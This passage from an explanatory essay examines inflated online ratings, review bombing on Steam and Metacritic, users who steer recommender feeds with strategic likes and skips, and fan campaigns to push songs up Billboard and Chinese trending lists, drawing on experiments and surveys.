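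Asking more detailed questions did not prevent inflation in this market either. Before the private question, employers rated freelancers from 1 to 5 on each of skills, quality of work, availability, adherence to schedule, communication and cooperation, and the site combined these ratings into one weighted score. Between January 2014 and May 2016, 82.8% of the combined scores were above 4.75. An employer who wants to spare a freelancer can give six high scores as easily as one. Separate questions should help more when they ask for facts, such as whether the work arrived on time, because a false answer is harder to excuse as generosity.

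Raters also disagree about what a star means, a separate problem that scales describing each level in words address. One employer gives five stars to anyone who finishes the job, while another saves them for the best worker she has ever hired. Filippas and colleagues allow for such differences in their method by letting the way satisfaction translates into a score vary by employer. A rater's experience on a site also matters. *Inflation in Reputation Systems?*, a study of reviewers in an online community, identifies three phases, newcomer, inflator and veteran, and concludes that newcomers who haven't yet absorbed the community's habits are less likely to inflate their ratings. A freelancer could therefore get a lower score because the employer is new to the site.

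Descriptions may also make people more honest. Ticking "among the best I have hired" for a mediocre worker is a more obvious lie than adding a star, which means a larger t in the model. There is some evidence for this in employers' use of "terrible", since they kept using the word while giving more stars alongside it. The private question also had described answers, and only 65.7% of employers chose the best one, "definitely yes". But because those answers were private, the wording can't fully explain the result.

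Future employers may start to ignore anyone without the top description, and raters would then face the same pressure to inflate descriptions as they did with stars. Janssen and Ribar suggest that people may write candid comments partly because they don't expect the text to affect a site's rankings. If so, a platform that ranked sellers by descriptions could remove the candour it was relying on. Described levels are worth adopting because they make ratings easier to compare, but they don't remove the reason to inflate. A new scale should be judged by whether its scores stay spread out after several years of public use, because a better spread in the first month is weak evidence.

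Platforms can also change what they display. The labour market shows a worker's score over the last six months more prominently than the lifetime score, which avoids comparing a rating from 2008 with one from 2015. A site could also show how each worker ranks against others rated in the same period. Neither change can distinguish between workers who all have five stars.

### If everyone knows that five stars means acceptable

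An inflated rating may not be a misreport, because the meaning of a rating can change. If every employer and freelancer understands five stars to mean "no serious problems", an employer who gives five stars to an adequate job is giving her honest opinion. Someone new to the site might misunderstand her, but the people she is addressing would understand what she meant.

This defence covers some of the suspicious ratings in the labour market. When the average is above 4.7, a public four stars from an employer who would never rehire the worker may be a warning that experienced users recognise. Scores above 4.75 are clearer misreports. They came from 15.7% of the employers who privately answered "definitely not" and 34.3% of those who answered "probably not". Together, these make up about 4% of all the ratings in Filippas and colleagues' comparison, and about a quarter of those from dissatisfied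 employers. Filippas and colleagues also found that employers who gave bad private feedback were far more likely to skip the public rating.

An inflated scale can lose information even when everyone understands it. If raters added one star to every score and the scale had no upper limit, readers could simply subtract the extra star. But with a limit of five, the jobs that deserved two and five stars in the worked example eventually get the same score, and even readers who know the convention can't tell them apart. In the 2017 working paper, Filippas and colleagues reported that scores had become less informative about worker quality over time.

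In *Market Performance and Review System Informativeness*, Louis, Markopoulos and colleagues ran a laboratory market in which 144 participants traded in groups of three buyers and three sellers for 90 rounds. The experimenters controlled how accurately reviews reflected each seller's previous choice of quality. In one version, most reviews were good whatever the seller had done, but a bad review was reliable evidence of low quality. Trading in that version created less value than when both good and bad reviews were accurate, but more than when neither was. Rare complaints can therefore keep an inflated rating system useful, as long as people still dare to make them.

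After 45 rounds, the experimenters made reviews accurate in every version, but trust did not recover among participants who had started with too many good reviews. This result doesn't explain why raters inflate their ratings, because the experimenters set the reviews. It does suggest that buyers may still distrust a rating scale after it has been repaired.

Outside the laboratory, people don't seem to discount inflated scores fully. *Inflation of online ratings can be beneficial and detrimental* (2022) reports that when a digital platform raised the ratings users saw for all restaurants, sales rose. This shouldn't have happened if users had understood the change and corrected for it. Users also tried fewer new restaurants, and sales became more concentrated among popular ones.

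That concentration is a particular problem for good newcomers, who need ratings to set them apart from bad ones. In the theoretical model of *Harvesting Ratings*, firms' efforts to collect good ratings make those ratings less informative, and consumers become reluctant to buy from a newcomer, even one with a good rating. Buyers can still judge an established seller by its long record and familiar name, which a new seller largely lacks.

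## Exaggerated scores and review bombing

Employers who inflate a freelancer's rating often do it to help the freelancer. Other raters choose their score to correct the displayed average, because they think it is higher or lower than the game or app deserves.

### Why an extreme score moves an average best

Suppose a site displays the mean of all scores from 0 to 10. Let n be the number of raters including the newest one, m the mean of everyone else's scores, and t her honest opinion, which is also the mean she would like the site to display. The score that would produce exactly t is

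r = t + (n − 1)(t − m).

If there are 100 raters, m is 6 and t is 7, she would have to report 7 + 99 × 1 = 106. The scale stops at 10, so her best option is 10. A 10 raises the mean to 6.04, while an honest 7 would raise it to 6.01. Neither changes the mean much, but the 10 has four times the effect and takes no more effort to enter. A moderate score is her best choice only if the others' mean is already between about 6.97 and 7.07, and that range narrows as more people rate.

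Raters who want a lower mean have the same reason to report 0. In this invented example, ten players rate a game that most of them think is fairly good:

| | Scores | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone is sincere | 4, 5, 5, 7, 7, 7, 8, 8, 8, 9 | 6.8 |
| Only the three least satisfied exaggerate | 0, 0, 0, 7, 7, 7, 8, 8, 8, 9 | 5.4 |
| Everyone exaggerates | 0, 0, 0, 10, 10, 10, 10, 10, 10, 10 | 7.0 |

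The mean is most distorted when only one side exaggerates. When everyone does, the misreports largely cancel out, as they can in the café example, but the mean becomes a headcount, so 7.0 means that seven players in ten wanted a score at least that high. Anyone looking at the individual scores would wrongly conclude that players either loved or hated the game.

Nobody in the last row can get a mean they prefer by changing their own score. Rollmann notes in *Voting over Resource Allocation* that the mean has only one such stable outcome when people choose a point on a single scale. That outcome is also efficient, meaning no alternative would please one person more without pleasing another less. But review sites may never reach it, because people arrive one at a time and the satisfied majority may not bother to respond. Displaying the median, as in the café example, would largely remove the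 reason to exaggerate.

### How far people exaggerate in practice

Laboratory experiments suggest that people exaggerate, but not always as much as they profitably could. Puppe and Rollmann (2021), in *Mean versus Median Voting in Multi-Dimensional Budget Allocation Problems*, had participants divide a fixed budget among public projects. Under the mean rule, participants behaved as theory predicts when the best strategy was easy to identify. Marchese and Montefiori (2011), in *Strategy versus sincerity in mean voting*, assigned participants preferences over how much of a public good to provide, so the sincere vote was known. The participants misreported only mildly, and the result fell between the sincere and fully strategic outcomes.

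Some reviewers of *The Last of Us Part II* admitted to exaggerating their scores. The game came out in June 2020 with excellent reviews from critics, but its user score on the review site Metacritic stayed below 5 out of 10 for the first few days. According to *Ideology-driven polarisation in online ratings*, very negative reviews were concentrated in the first four to six days, and a wave of very positive ones followed. Some of these later reviewers wrote that the game didn't deserve a 10 but that they were giving it one to offset the unfairly low scores. This is unusually direct evidence of strategic misreporting, because these reviewers stated both their honest opinion and their reason for departing from it.

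The study doesn't include a count of the reviewers who admitted this. About 70% of the scores in its 51,120 English-language reviews were 0, 1 or 10, but some of those were surely sincere. A keyword search found that about two in five reviews mentioned other people's bias or dishonesty. Of these, 39% gave a 10 and 27% gave a 0 or 1, so reviewers who objected to others more often pushed the score up than down. After 40 days and about 65,000 reviews in all languages, the user score settled at about 5.7, still well below the typical Metacritic score of 7.

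### Rating one's competitors

Reviewers who compete with the people they rate may benefit from lowering a rival's score, even if they think the score is fair. Balietti, Goldstone and Helbing (2016), in *Peer review and competition in the art exhibition game*, tested this in a laboratory version of scientific publishing. One of the researchers described the set-up in The Conversation's *Here's how competition makes peer review more unfair*. The 144 participants drew images and submitted them to a choice of exhibitions. In each round, every reviewer scored three other people's images from 0 to 10, and artists and reviewers didn't know each other's identities. Images with high scores went on display and earned money. In one version each displayed image earned a fixed amount, while in the competitive version the successful artists shared the reward.

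In the competitive version, many reviewers gave lower scores to images competing with their own for the same exhibition. Reviewers also agreed less with one another, and RealKM's *Brain power* (2016) reports that the rejection rate rose by 20%. Anonymous reviewing evidently doesn't stop reviewers from marking down rivals, though it does protect them from retaliation.

Sincere harshness doesn't explain this pattern well, because a harsh reviewer should be equally severe whichever exhibition an image was sent to, and whether or not the reward is fixed. The researchers collected 23,627 ratings from 620 outsiders with nothing to gain. Judged by the outsiders' standards, competition led reviewers to reject more good images, so they hadn't simply become better at spotting bad ones.

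Stelmakh, Shah and Singh point out in *Catch Me if I Can* (2020) that when mean scores decide the final order, a purely selfish reviewer does best by giving every work the lowest score. Requiring reviewers to rank the works instead prevents this, because one work has to come first. It also makes cheating harder to plan, because the best false ranking depends on how good the reviewer's own work is.

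The researchers turned that dependence into a test for strategic rankings:

1. For each reviewer, they calculate how much her ranking helps her own work, compared with a random ranking of the same works.
2. They repeat the calculation many times after randomly reassigning who wrote which work.
3. If rankings help the real authors much more than the randomly assigned ones, at least some reviewers were probably taking their own work into account.

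A harsh but honest reviewer would submit the same ranking no matter which work was her own, so harshness alone shouldn't trigger the test. But the test assumes that honest errors are unrelated to the reviewer's own work. A student who misread an exam question could break that assumption by sincerely preferring answers with the same mistake.

To see how people cheat, Stelmakh and colleagues had 55 students play a ranking game. Each player had a number for the quality of their work and saw the numbers of the four players they had to rank. The correct order was therefore obvious, so sincere harshness couldn't explain a false ranking. The researchers told the students to manipulate the result, so the experiment shows how they cheated but not how often people cheat without being told to.

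In the first round, about half of the students whose strategy the researchers could classify reversed the correct order, which gains nothing on average. By the fourth round, 96% had learned to put their closest rivals last and players who posed no threat first. When the test had honest rankings for comparison, it detected manipulation in 61% of trials using first-round data and 100% using fourth-round data, but without them it never detected more than 17%.

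Employers seldom have an honest ranking to check ratings against, so *Discovery of Bias and Strategic Behavior in Crowdsourced Performance Assessment* compares ratings from colleagues of the same rank with ratings from everyone else. Both groups should give higher scores to employees who have met the requirements for promotion. If colleagues of the same rank give those employees less credit than other raters do, general harshness can't explain it, because the shortfall is specific to employees who are about to compete with those colleagues.

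Organisers can also use rules under which a reviewer's ranking has no effect on her own result. Stelmakh and colleagues warn that such rules use the reviews less efficiently and may lead reviewers to put in less effort.

### Thumbs up or thumbs down

Steam, Valve's online store for PC games, asks players whether they recommend a game and displays a verdict based on the share who say yes. Players can't exaggerate on a scale with only two options, so a furious player has no more influence on the verdict than a mildly disappointed one.

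Players can still vote insincerely. Suppose a player would recommend a game but thinks 80% approval would be fair, and sees that it has 95%. A thumbs-down brings the figure closer to 80%, so she has a reason to reject a game she likes. Similarly, someone who dislikes a game but thinks protesters have treated it unfairly has a reason to recommend it. A two-option scale also loses the difference between "good" and "superb", even when everyone is sincere.

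### Complaints about the product and protests about something else

Even a large number of negative reviews doesn't show how many people misreported. In 2021 the stock-trading app Robinhood restricted trading in shares that users of the online forum Reddit were buying, and angry reviews followed. Google removed roughly 100,000 of them, according to *What Review Bombing Tells Us About the Future of Dissent* (Wirzburger, 2026). The removed reviews probably came both from customers who couldn't buy shares and from people who had never used the app but wanted to punish the company. The customers' one-star ratings may be sincere, since the app is for trading, but the other reviewers had no experience of the product to report.

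In 2026, the card game *Slay the Spire 2* drew negative Steam reviews for two reasons in quick succession. ComicBook.com's *Steam Best-Selling Game Review Bombed by PC Gamers* reports that unpopular updates had already lowered its rating from "Overwhelmingly Positive" to "Mixed". Players then noticed that the credits listed the media critic Anita Sarkeesian as a consultant, and the rating fell to "Mostly Negative". Of the 51,859 reviews posted in the previous 30 days, 65% were negative. The updates had changed the game, but nobody outside the studio knew what Sarkeesian had advised on. The total doesn't separate the two complaints, but protest over her role can't explain the whole decline because the rating had already fallen to "Mixed".

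Reading the reviews only partly helps to identify review bombing. Nearly two-thirds of the reviews of *The Last of Us Part II* that mentioned technical matters such as graphics, music or story still gave a 0, 1 or 10. Negative reviews also focused more on these matters as the weeks passed. *Ideology-driven polarisation in online ratings* suggests that protesters may have realised that political complaints were backfiring and turned to technical ones. Another possibility is that later reviewers had played more of the game.

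A burst of reviews also does not prove that one person was behind it. About 79% of the accounts that reviewed the game in English had reviewed nothing else on Metacritic, so some people may have opened extra accounts. There is little sign that the negative campaign relied more heavily on these single-review accounts, because they gave a slightly higher average score than experienced ones (5.15 compared with 4.63). The researchers flagged fewer than 4% of the English reviews as suspicious, but that figure may be too low because Metacritic might have deleted some suspicious reviews before the researchers collected their data.

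### What platforms do, and whether it works

Valve uses software and human moderators to look for unusual bursts of reviews on Steam. If it classifies a burst as "off-topic activity", it excludes that period's reviews from the game's review score by default, although shoppers can change the setting. Steam also displays a graph of reviews over time. HotHardware's *Steam Under Fire As Game Devs Report Rising Hate Speech* quotes Valve as saying it doesn't try to "moderate reviews based on accuracy".

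Excluding all reviews from a period is an imprecise remedy when people have several reasons to complain. If Steam excluded the 30 days in which players protested about Sarkeesian, it would also discard complaints about the updates and roughly 18,000 positive reviews. Shoppers would then see an older rating for a game that had since changed.

Purchase checks make each review more expensive and exclude people who have never owned the product, including some with relevant knowledge, such as someone who tried a game at a friend's house. They do little to stop customers who are angry about something other than the product. *Dataset of Negative Reviews from Steam and Metacritic* (Gutiérrez-Manjón, Gómez García and Bonales Daimiel, 2026) contains 18,250 negative reviews of six games that a group on Steam had flagged for "woke" content, and 13,095 of the reviews came from verified buyers on Steam.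 The dataset doesn't show how many of these buyers were protesting, but *Slay the Spire 2* is a clear case of a protest on a site that checks purchases.

Other sites delete reviews or delay them. Google and Amazon reserve the right to remove reviews and ban users for "rating manipulation" or "inauthentic content", terms that Wirzburger says they don't define clearly. Metacritic blocks user reviews of new games for 36 hours after release according to Wirzburger, or at least 48 hours according to *A NLP Approach to "Review Bombing" in Metacritic PC Videogames User Ratings* (2024). The delay gives people time to play a game before reviewing it, but organised protesters can wait until it ends. YouTube hid the number of dislikes on videos, and the film site Rotten Tomatoes removed ratings of how much people were looking forward to a film.

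There is little evidence on whether these measures make scores more accurate. Deleting one-star reviews automatically raises an average, even if the reviewers meant what they wrote, so a higher score afterwards doesn't prove that the measure worked. Deletions also make past campaigns harder to study. *Ideology-driven polarisation in online ratings* gives reasons to doubt that suppression works well overall, because the damage is done once the media report a campaign, while acting earlier can look like political bias. It also reports that Google searches for "review bombing" increased from 2020 to 2022, but this is weak evidence that platforms failed to discourage the practice, since the increase may only reflect more news coverage.

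The study proposes nearly the opposite of Rotten Tomatoes' change. A site would let people rate a game before release and again afterwards, and would keep both scores. It could then more easily recognise a sudden rise in new accounts before release as suspicious, and compare each person's expectations with their later opinion. The study also suggests that experienced users act as jurors on reviews the site selects for them, with their verdicts affecting how much each review counts. Both ideas are untested, and jurors who cared about the score would also have reason to vote strategically.

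### Manipulation or dissent?

Platforms describe review bombing as manipulation because it makes scores less useful to shoppers. Someone deciding whether to buy a game wants to know if it runs well and is fun, and a score based largely on reactions to a name in the credits is little help. Review bombing can also hurt developers personally. HotHardware describes an antisemitic review about the developer Natalie Lawhead that Steam's moderators initially allowed.

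Wirzburger accepts that abuse and disinformation are real harms, but argues that platforms treat dissent as if it were the same. Some customers care as much about how a company treats its workers as about how well its product works, and he objects to platforms deciding for them what is relevant. He argues that platforms mainly suppress whatever makes shopping less smooth. In one of his examples, from 2019, Steam moderated campaigns against game developers who had signed exclusive deals with a rival store. Protesters considered those deals bad for consumers. He wants platforms to be more open about their decisions and to distinguish harmful speech from useful speech.

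Much of this dispute is about what a platform asks players to judge. If Steam asks whether a player recommends a game, a player who objects to how the studio treats its staff can sincerely say no. That objection is much less relevant if the question is about the game's quality. Platforms are therefore wrong to call every protest rating inauthentic. But a rating is insincere if the player thinks the game deserves a higher score, even if the protest is for a good cause.

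Asking separate questions about the product and the company would let people protest without distorting the quality score, although determined protesters could still give both the lowest mark. Deleting reviews that mention politics would be a poor substitute. In the English reviews of *The Last of Us Part II*, those that combined political or moral objections with comments on the game itself were among the richest in vocabulary, which suggests that their writers made some effort to explain themselves.

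## Acting to train one's own recommendations

People who exaggerate a review want to change a score that everyone sees. On sites that recommend songs, videos or films, people can also try to shape what the algorithm will recommend to them later by changing how they interact with content. This is called user strategization.

Users have a lot at stake because many find most of what they watch through recommendations. *Recommending to Strategic Users* (Haupt, Hadfield-Menell and Podimata, 2023) cites a 2015 study that found recommendations accounted for 80% of the hours people streamed on Netflix.

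### How a recommender infers taste

A recommender is software that predicts which items a user will respond to. Its data include explicit feedback, such as likes and comments, and implicit feedback, such as what the user plays and how long she stays.

Suppose a music site divides its listeners into jazz fans, who play 80% of jazz songs to the end, and pop fans, who finish only 20% of them. A new listener is equally likely to be either. If she skips her first jazz song, the probability that she is a jazz fan falls from 50% to 20%:

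(0.5 × 0.2) ÷ (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.8) = 0.2

If she lets the song finish, the probability rises to 80%. Real recommenders use far more categories and signals, but they too can learn a lot about one person from a few actions.

The calculation assumes that people skip songs because they don't like them, but a listener may skip a jazz song they like to keep their feed from becoming all jazz. Someone who wants more local news may press "like" on a post about her town without reading it. In both cases the site would wrongly count an attempt to influence the feed as a reaction to the song or post.

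### What changed in the music-player experiment

In their music-player experiment, Cen and colleagues independently varied whether participants expected personal recommendations and whether they heard that likes or listening time would matter more to the algorithm. If people strategize, both should affect their behaviour. In the first session, before mentioning likes or listening time, the researchers asked everyone to behave as they would on Spotify or Pandora.

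| Behaviour in the second session | Told that likes matter more (compared with no information) | Told that listening time matters more (compared with no information) | Promised recommendations (compared with no promise) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Songs liked or disliked | 2.9 more | 3.0 fewer | 3.6 more |
| Skips within five seconds | no clear change | no clear change | 3.0 more |
| Other clicks on the player | no clear change | no clear change | 6.9 more |
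| Average listening time per song | no clear change | no clear change | shorter |
| Variation in listening time | smaller, but not statistically significant | larger, but not statistically significant | smaller |

Participants who were told that likes mattered gave a like or dislike to 11.7 songs on average, compared with 6.4 among those told about listening time. The ratio is about 1.8, slightly below the 1.9 in the paper's summary.

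Participants who expected recommendations spent less time on each song and gave more feedback. They seem to have given up some listening pleasure to tell the algorithm more about their taste. Someone who skips quickly hears more songs in five minutes and so has more chances to press "like", but counting likes per song didn't change Cen and colleagues' interpretation.

One result fits the theory less well. People who expect recommendations should care more about how the algorithm works, yet the information about likes or listening time did not clearly affect them more than it affected everyone else. Cen and colleagues suggest that participants already believed likes were the best way to influence an algorithm. Some participants may also have acted on the information out of habit, even though they had nothing to gain.

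### Were participants trying to please the researchers?

An instruction that mentions likes could prompt people to press "like" simply because the researchers seem to want it. Psychologists call this experimenter demand. Cen and colleagues give three reasons to think it isn't the main explanation:

- Each participant saw only one description of the study's purpose, so it was hard to guess what the researchers were comparing. The promise of recommendations still changed all five kinds of behaviour, including clicks that the instructions never mentioned.
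- Participants who were told about listening time used the like and dislike buttons less, although their instructions didn't mention those buttons.
- Younger and older people responded differently. The promise of recommendations led participants under 35 to make 5.6 more quick skips, compared with 1.3 more among older participants, who instead increased their likes and other clicks.

The first argument is persuasive, but the second is weaker because someone who hears that listening time matters more can easily guess that likes matter less to the researchers. The age difference was statistically significant only for quick skips.

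The promise of recommendations led people who used music recommendations more than once a week to like or dislike 4.7 more songs, compared with 1.5 more for less frequent users. Frequent users have more to gain from better recommendations, which could explain the gap more easily than politeness. The promise might still have made people more helpful by telling them that an algorithm was trying to learn their taste, so experimenter demand may account for some of the results, but probably not most of them.

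### Behaviour outside the laboratory

After the experiment, Cen and colleagues asked participants whether they ever try to "talk" to their algorithm or "hide" things from it. About 47% described clear strategizing, 28% described none, and the other answers were ambiguous. These figures are rough because ChatGPT classified the answers in ten separate sessions, and the share it counted as strategic had a standard deviation of 19 percentage points. The question also gave examples of strategizing, which may have encouraged people to say yes.

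Haupt and colleagues surveyed 100 American TikTok users and found that about 60% took steps to influence their feed. The 21% of respondents who made sure to watch what they wanted to see more of may also have enjoyed it, in which case they misreported nothing. The respondents came from a paid online panel and were older than typical TikTok users, so the survey doesn't show how common the behaviour is among TikTok users in general.

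The written answers in the two surveys are more informative than the percentages. One participant in the music experiment hated a song by Blink-182 but gave it a thumbs-up because he loved the band and wanted more punk. A YouTube user clicked "like" on videos he disliked and "dislike" on videos he enjoyed, to stay unpredictable. Other people withheld information without giving a false report, by using private browsing or opening separate accounts so that a friend's link wouldn't affect their recommendations.

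Some users also try to influence other people's feeds. *Beyond Explicit and Implicit* (2025) cites research on TikTok users who followed accounts and shared posts partly to resist the suppression of marginalised groups. Users can also coordinate their signals for this purpose.

Users are right that a temporary change in behaviour can affect what they see later. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) describes a large randomised field experiment in which a platform ran a temporary campaign to promote social good. The recommender learned from what users did during the campaign, and their feeds stayed different and more engaging after it ended. Because the platform prompted the change, the experiment doesn't show how well users can steer a feed deliberately.

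### How hiding a preference can help the platform

*User Strategization and Trustworthy Algorithms* (Cen, Ilyas and Mądry, 2023) models a user and a platform as players in a repeated game. The platform first commits to an algorithm. The user, who knows how the algorithm works, then chooses how to respond to recommendations. After each response, the platform updates its estimate of her. A strategic user considers which recommendations she will get once that estimate has settled.

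Their example is a film site that sorts users into three groups: those who watch only horror, only comedy, or both. Suppose Ana enjoys 80% of the horror films and 50% of the comedies. If she clicks on everything she enjoys, the site treats her as someone who watches both and recommends equal numbers of each. Out of 100 recommendations, she then enjoys 40 horror films and 25 comedies, 65 in total. If she ignores every comedy, the site recommends almost nothing but horror, and she enjoys about 80. The site, which is designed to get clicks, also gets about 80 instead of 65.

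The first main result is that, with a fixed algorithm, strategizing can benefit both the user and the platform if their interests are similar enough. The user's false signals compensate for the platform's crude categories.

The second result is that the same signals can mislead a platform that wants to change its algorithm. Suppose the film site considers showing everyone half horror and half comedy, regardless of what they click. Ana's record contains no clicks on comedies, so the site predicts that she will click 40 of every 100 recommendations. But she would click 65, because under the new rule she has no reason to avoid comedies. Cen and colleagues prove that such errors can be very large even when the new algorithm is almost identical to the old one, but their proof doesn't establish how common these cases are.

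More detailed categories may not solve the problem. A new category may match Ana's pretended taste more closely but come with recommendations she likes less. She would then change her behaviour again, and the site could end up with fewer clicks than before.

Ordinary product tests can go wrong for a related reason. A company may try a new algorithm, see more likes and conclude that users prefer it, even though they dislike its recommendations and are pressing "like" more often to correct them.

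The company could switch to a signal that users don't know about, such as how fast they scroll, but users may find out and start managing that too. Cen and colleagues instead recommend making the algorithm trustworthy, meaning that users have no reason to strategize and are guaranteed some minimum benefit. They suggest offering users a choice of algorithms and ways to send feedback.

### Why a jazz fan might skip a hit

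Haupt and colleagues study a site that tests new users' tastes before settling on what to recommend. Their main result is that users exaggerate how much they differ from people with other tastes. Members of a minority may even avoid popular content that they like.

Suppose a jazz fan also enjoys chart hits. Listening to the hits during the test period is worth 1 to her, and being recognised as a jazz fan afterwards is worth 2. The test songs are random, and there is a 60% chance that they include no jazz. If they include none and she listens to the hits, the site will take her for a typical pop fan. Listening to the hits therefore has an expected value of 1 + 0.4 × 2 = 1.8. If she skips them, the site can tell that she isn't a pop fan and she gets 2, so she skips songs she likes.

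In this model, the site and its users have the same goal, so users misreport even without a conflict of interest. Their strategizing can still harm other jazz fans. If strategic fans all skip the hits, the site learns an exaggerated profile of a jazz fan, and a fan who behaves naturally is less likely to match it.

Haupt and colleagues suggest that a site could give minority tastes more weight, choose test content that people enjoy but that also reveals differences between them, or promise to ignore plays of content that nearly everyone likes. The promise, which they call an "automatic incognito mode", would let the jazz fan enjoy the hits without affecting her recommendations, but the site would have less information about her and might make worse recommendations later.

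Both models assume that users understand the algorithm, but real users often have to guess. When Haupt and colleagues asked people what they would watch to get more sports videos, most chose beard-cutting in one scenario and weight loss in another. More than half relied on conventional ideas about what men and women watch. Real attempts to steer a feed may therefore be less effective than Ana's, and may make users look more stereotypical than they are.

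### Is it a misreport at all?

Whether this counts as misreporting depends on what we take a play or a like to mean. The Blink-182 listener gave a false report if a thumbs-up means "I enjoyed this song", but a true one if it means "play me more like this", because he did want more punk. The YouTube user who deliberately reversed his likes and dislikes was misreporting under either reading.

Both were strategic by the baseline used so far, which treats the most enjoyable response at each moment as the sincere one. That baseline is useful for detecting changes in behaviour, but momentary enjoyment is a poor guide to what people want from a recommender. *Recommendation and Temptation* (2024) criticises conventional recommenders for assuming that one measure of benefit explains all of a user's choices. Someone can spend an hour on celebrity gossip and sincerely wish the site would stop showing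 it. If she forces herself to scroll past, her behaviour is strategic, but the site can learn more about her wishes from it than from the hour of viewing.

Whether a signal is truthful can depend on what it is used for. The thumbs-up for Blink-182 is good evidence of what to play that listener next, but bad evidence of how good the song is or whether to recommend it to strangers. It would be a mistake to classify all such signals as manipulation, or all of them as honest reviews.

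### Direct controls

If people send indirect signals because they lack a better way to say what they want, a button that lets them say it directly should reduce the need for those signals. Haupt and colleagues argue that explicit feedback spares users from choosing between enjoying something now and getting good recommendations later. But they go too far in suggesting that platforms can use such feedback without worrying about strategic behaviour, since people in the music experiment gave a thumbs-up to songs they hated. A button labelled "show me more like this" would be easier to interpret than "like", because people who pressed it to change their recommendations would also be answering sincerely.

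Shirali (2025), in *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences*, calculates how much a direct signal could help. In his model, a user decides deliberately whether to start watching or listening, but impulse determines how long she continues. The platform is designed to keep her as long as possible. She can steer it by refusing tempting content, but this makes her worse off at first and benefits her only later.

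Suppose someone who is working values calm music at 5 per recommendation and a distracting favourite singer at 4, but listens to the singer for twice as long. Most other listeners want the singer, so the site recommends her by default. In Shirali's model, refusing the singer's songs is worthwhile only if the listener looks more than this many recommendations ahead:

5 ÷ (5 − 4) = 5

Now the site adds a "not interested" button, and pressing it takes effort worth 0.5. The threshold falls to

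(5 − (4 × 0.5 − 0.5)) ÷ (5 − 4) = 3.5

where the first 0.5 is how long calm music holds her attention relative to the singer. The button helps because she can tell the site what she wants and still play some of the singer's songs. It doesn't remove the need for indirect signals completely, since in the model she still has to refuse some of them. The calculation also assumes that the site responds to the button.

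Some TikTok users doubt that the "Not Interested" button works. *When 'For You' Isn't For You* (2026), an audit of how much control users have over TikTok's feed, cites reports that pressing it fails to stop similar and potentially harmful videos. The audit uses sock puppets, accounts that researchers operate to imitate users. It also warns that a control can have a measurable effect and still fall short of what users expect. People who press the button and see little change have good reason to go back to skipping videos they like to steer their feed.

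Tests with sock puppet accounts can show whether a button changes the feed, but not whether real people behave more naturally when it does, because the accounts have no tastes to hide. A direct test would give a working feed control to a random half of users and check whether they stop skipping content they enjoy.

The TikTok survey by Haupt and colleagues offers weaker evidence. When asked about a private mode that would not record what they watched, about 30% of respondents said they would watch a wider range of videos. Nine of the 100 said they would watch things they currently avoid to keep their feed from getting clogged. Another 14 said they would change nothing because they didn't want less personal recommendations. These are only stated intentions, but they suggest that some people would stop hiding their tastes if they could watch a video without training the feed.

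Ten respondents said they would watch content they currently avoid being associated with, including videos they found embarrassing or risky. A "not interested" button or an editable list of interests wouldn't help them much, because they want to watch those videos without leaving a record.

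## Fan campaigns on music charts and trending lists

Fans of a singer often act together to change a list that everyone sees, such as a music chart or a social media site's trending topics. Their reports are plays, purchases, likes and comments. A listener who skips songs to steer her own feed, by contrast, acts alone and mostly changes only what she hears.

### How plays and sales become a rank

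Billboard publishes the best-known American charts, the Billboard 200 for albums and the Hot 100 for songs. Both combine several kinds of listening and buying, so Billboard and its data company, Luminate, convert everything into one unit and rank by the total. According to Luminate's *Equivalent weighting*, each of these adds one unit to an album's total in 2026:

- one purchase of the album
- ten purchases of individual songs as downloads
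- 1,000 streams by paying subscribers
- 2,500 streams on free services supported by advertising

On the Hot 100, buying a song once counts as much as 100 subscriber streams or 250 ad-supported ones, and radio play counts too.

A fan can use these weights to compare streaming with buying. A three-minute song on repeat plays 20 times an hour, so a subscriber would need 50 hours to add one album unit, while buying the album adds one immediately. On the Hot 100, one download counts as much as five hours of repeats. Fans who can afford it therefore do better to buy, though those with more time than money can still help by streaming. These figures assume that the streaming service counts every repeat, which it may not.

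Fans can also raise an album's chart position by buying it in the same week, because the main charts cover one week. If fans buy 50,000 copies evenly over ten weeks, the album gets 5,000 sales a week, but if the same fans all buy in one week, it gets 50,000 and probably ranks much higher.

### Turning the formula into instructions

Fans publish instructions for each other based on how the charts count streams and sales. p1source's *Billboard Guide* gives the exact hours of the tracking week, from Friday midnight to Thursday night Eastern Time. It lists the services that count and warns that gifts on iTunes don't. It also suggests starting a free trial of a premium service, because subscriber streams carry more weight.

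Some fans used to buy the same download repeatedly. In 2022, Billboard began counting only one digital sale per customer per week, though the limit didn't cover physical albums. International Business Times' *Billboard Introduces New Rules For Its Charts; BTS ARMY Reacts* (2022) quotes fans of the Korean group BTS who saw the rule as an attack on the group. One argued it would hurt small artists more, because they earn so little from streaming. The p1source guide now tells fans to buy one copy per customer, and describes this as a lifetime limit.

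Artists and record companies also design their sales around the chart formula. They used to include albums in the price of concert tickets or T-shirts, so a sale could count even if the buyer only wanted the shirt. Billboard began requiring those buyers to opt in to the album (Official Charts, *Billboard announces new chart rules*). In 2023 it readmitted some bundles as "fan packs", with at most two per album and only with physical copies (Complete Music Update, 2023). In 2025 it added rules on minimum prices, bots and exclusive versions sold directly to fans, which American Songwriter (2025) presents as a defence against chart manipulation.

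Luminate's *About the Charts* states that any promotional tactic missing from the eligibility rules doesn't count, so Billboard doesn't have to anticipate every trick. It also states that the two companies review the rules every quarter. The weights are public, but the full eligibility rules require a login, so fans can know how much a sale counts without knowing every reason Billboard might reject it.

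### Inside Chinese fan clubs

Many platforms reveal much less about how they rank things. *Let's Influence Algorithms Together* (Xiao, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) studied how fans cope with this. From 2021 to 2023, the researchers followed 43 "core fans" of Chinese celebrities or Korean pop stars who organised campaigns in 12 Chinese fan clubs. They interviewed all 43 and 15 ordinary members, and ran three focus groups. Two of the researchers also took part in the campaigns, spending one to two hours each weekday on tasks such as liking, reposting and commenting.

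This gave the researchers unusually close access, but they weren't neutral observers. Organisers sometimes adopted their suggestions, and one researcher was herself a core fan. They also mainly studied successful clubs, so their findings are poor evidence of how often campaigns work.

Organisers guessed that about 10% of a club's followers joined in simple daily tasks, 3–5% in complicated ones, and up to 20% around a major event such as an album release. At those rates, a club with a million followers would have about 100,000 people active on an ordinary day, so reaching the "millions of fans" in the paper's subtitle would take many clubs or much larger ones.

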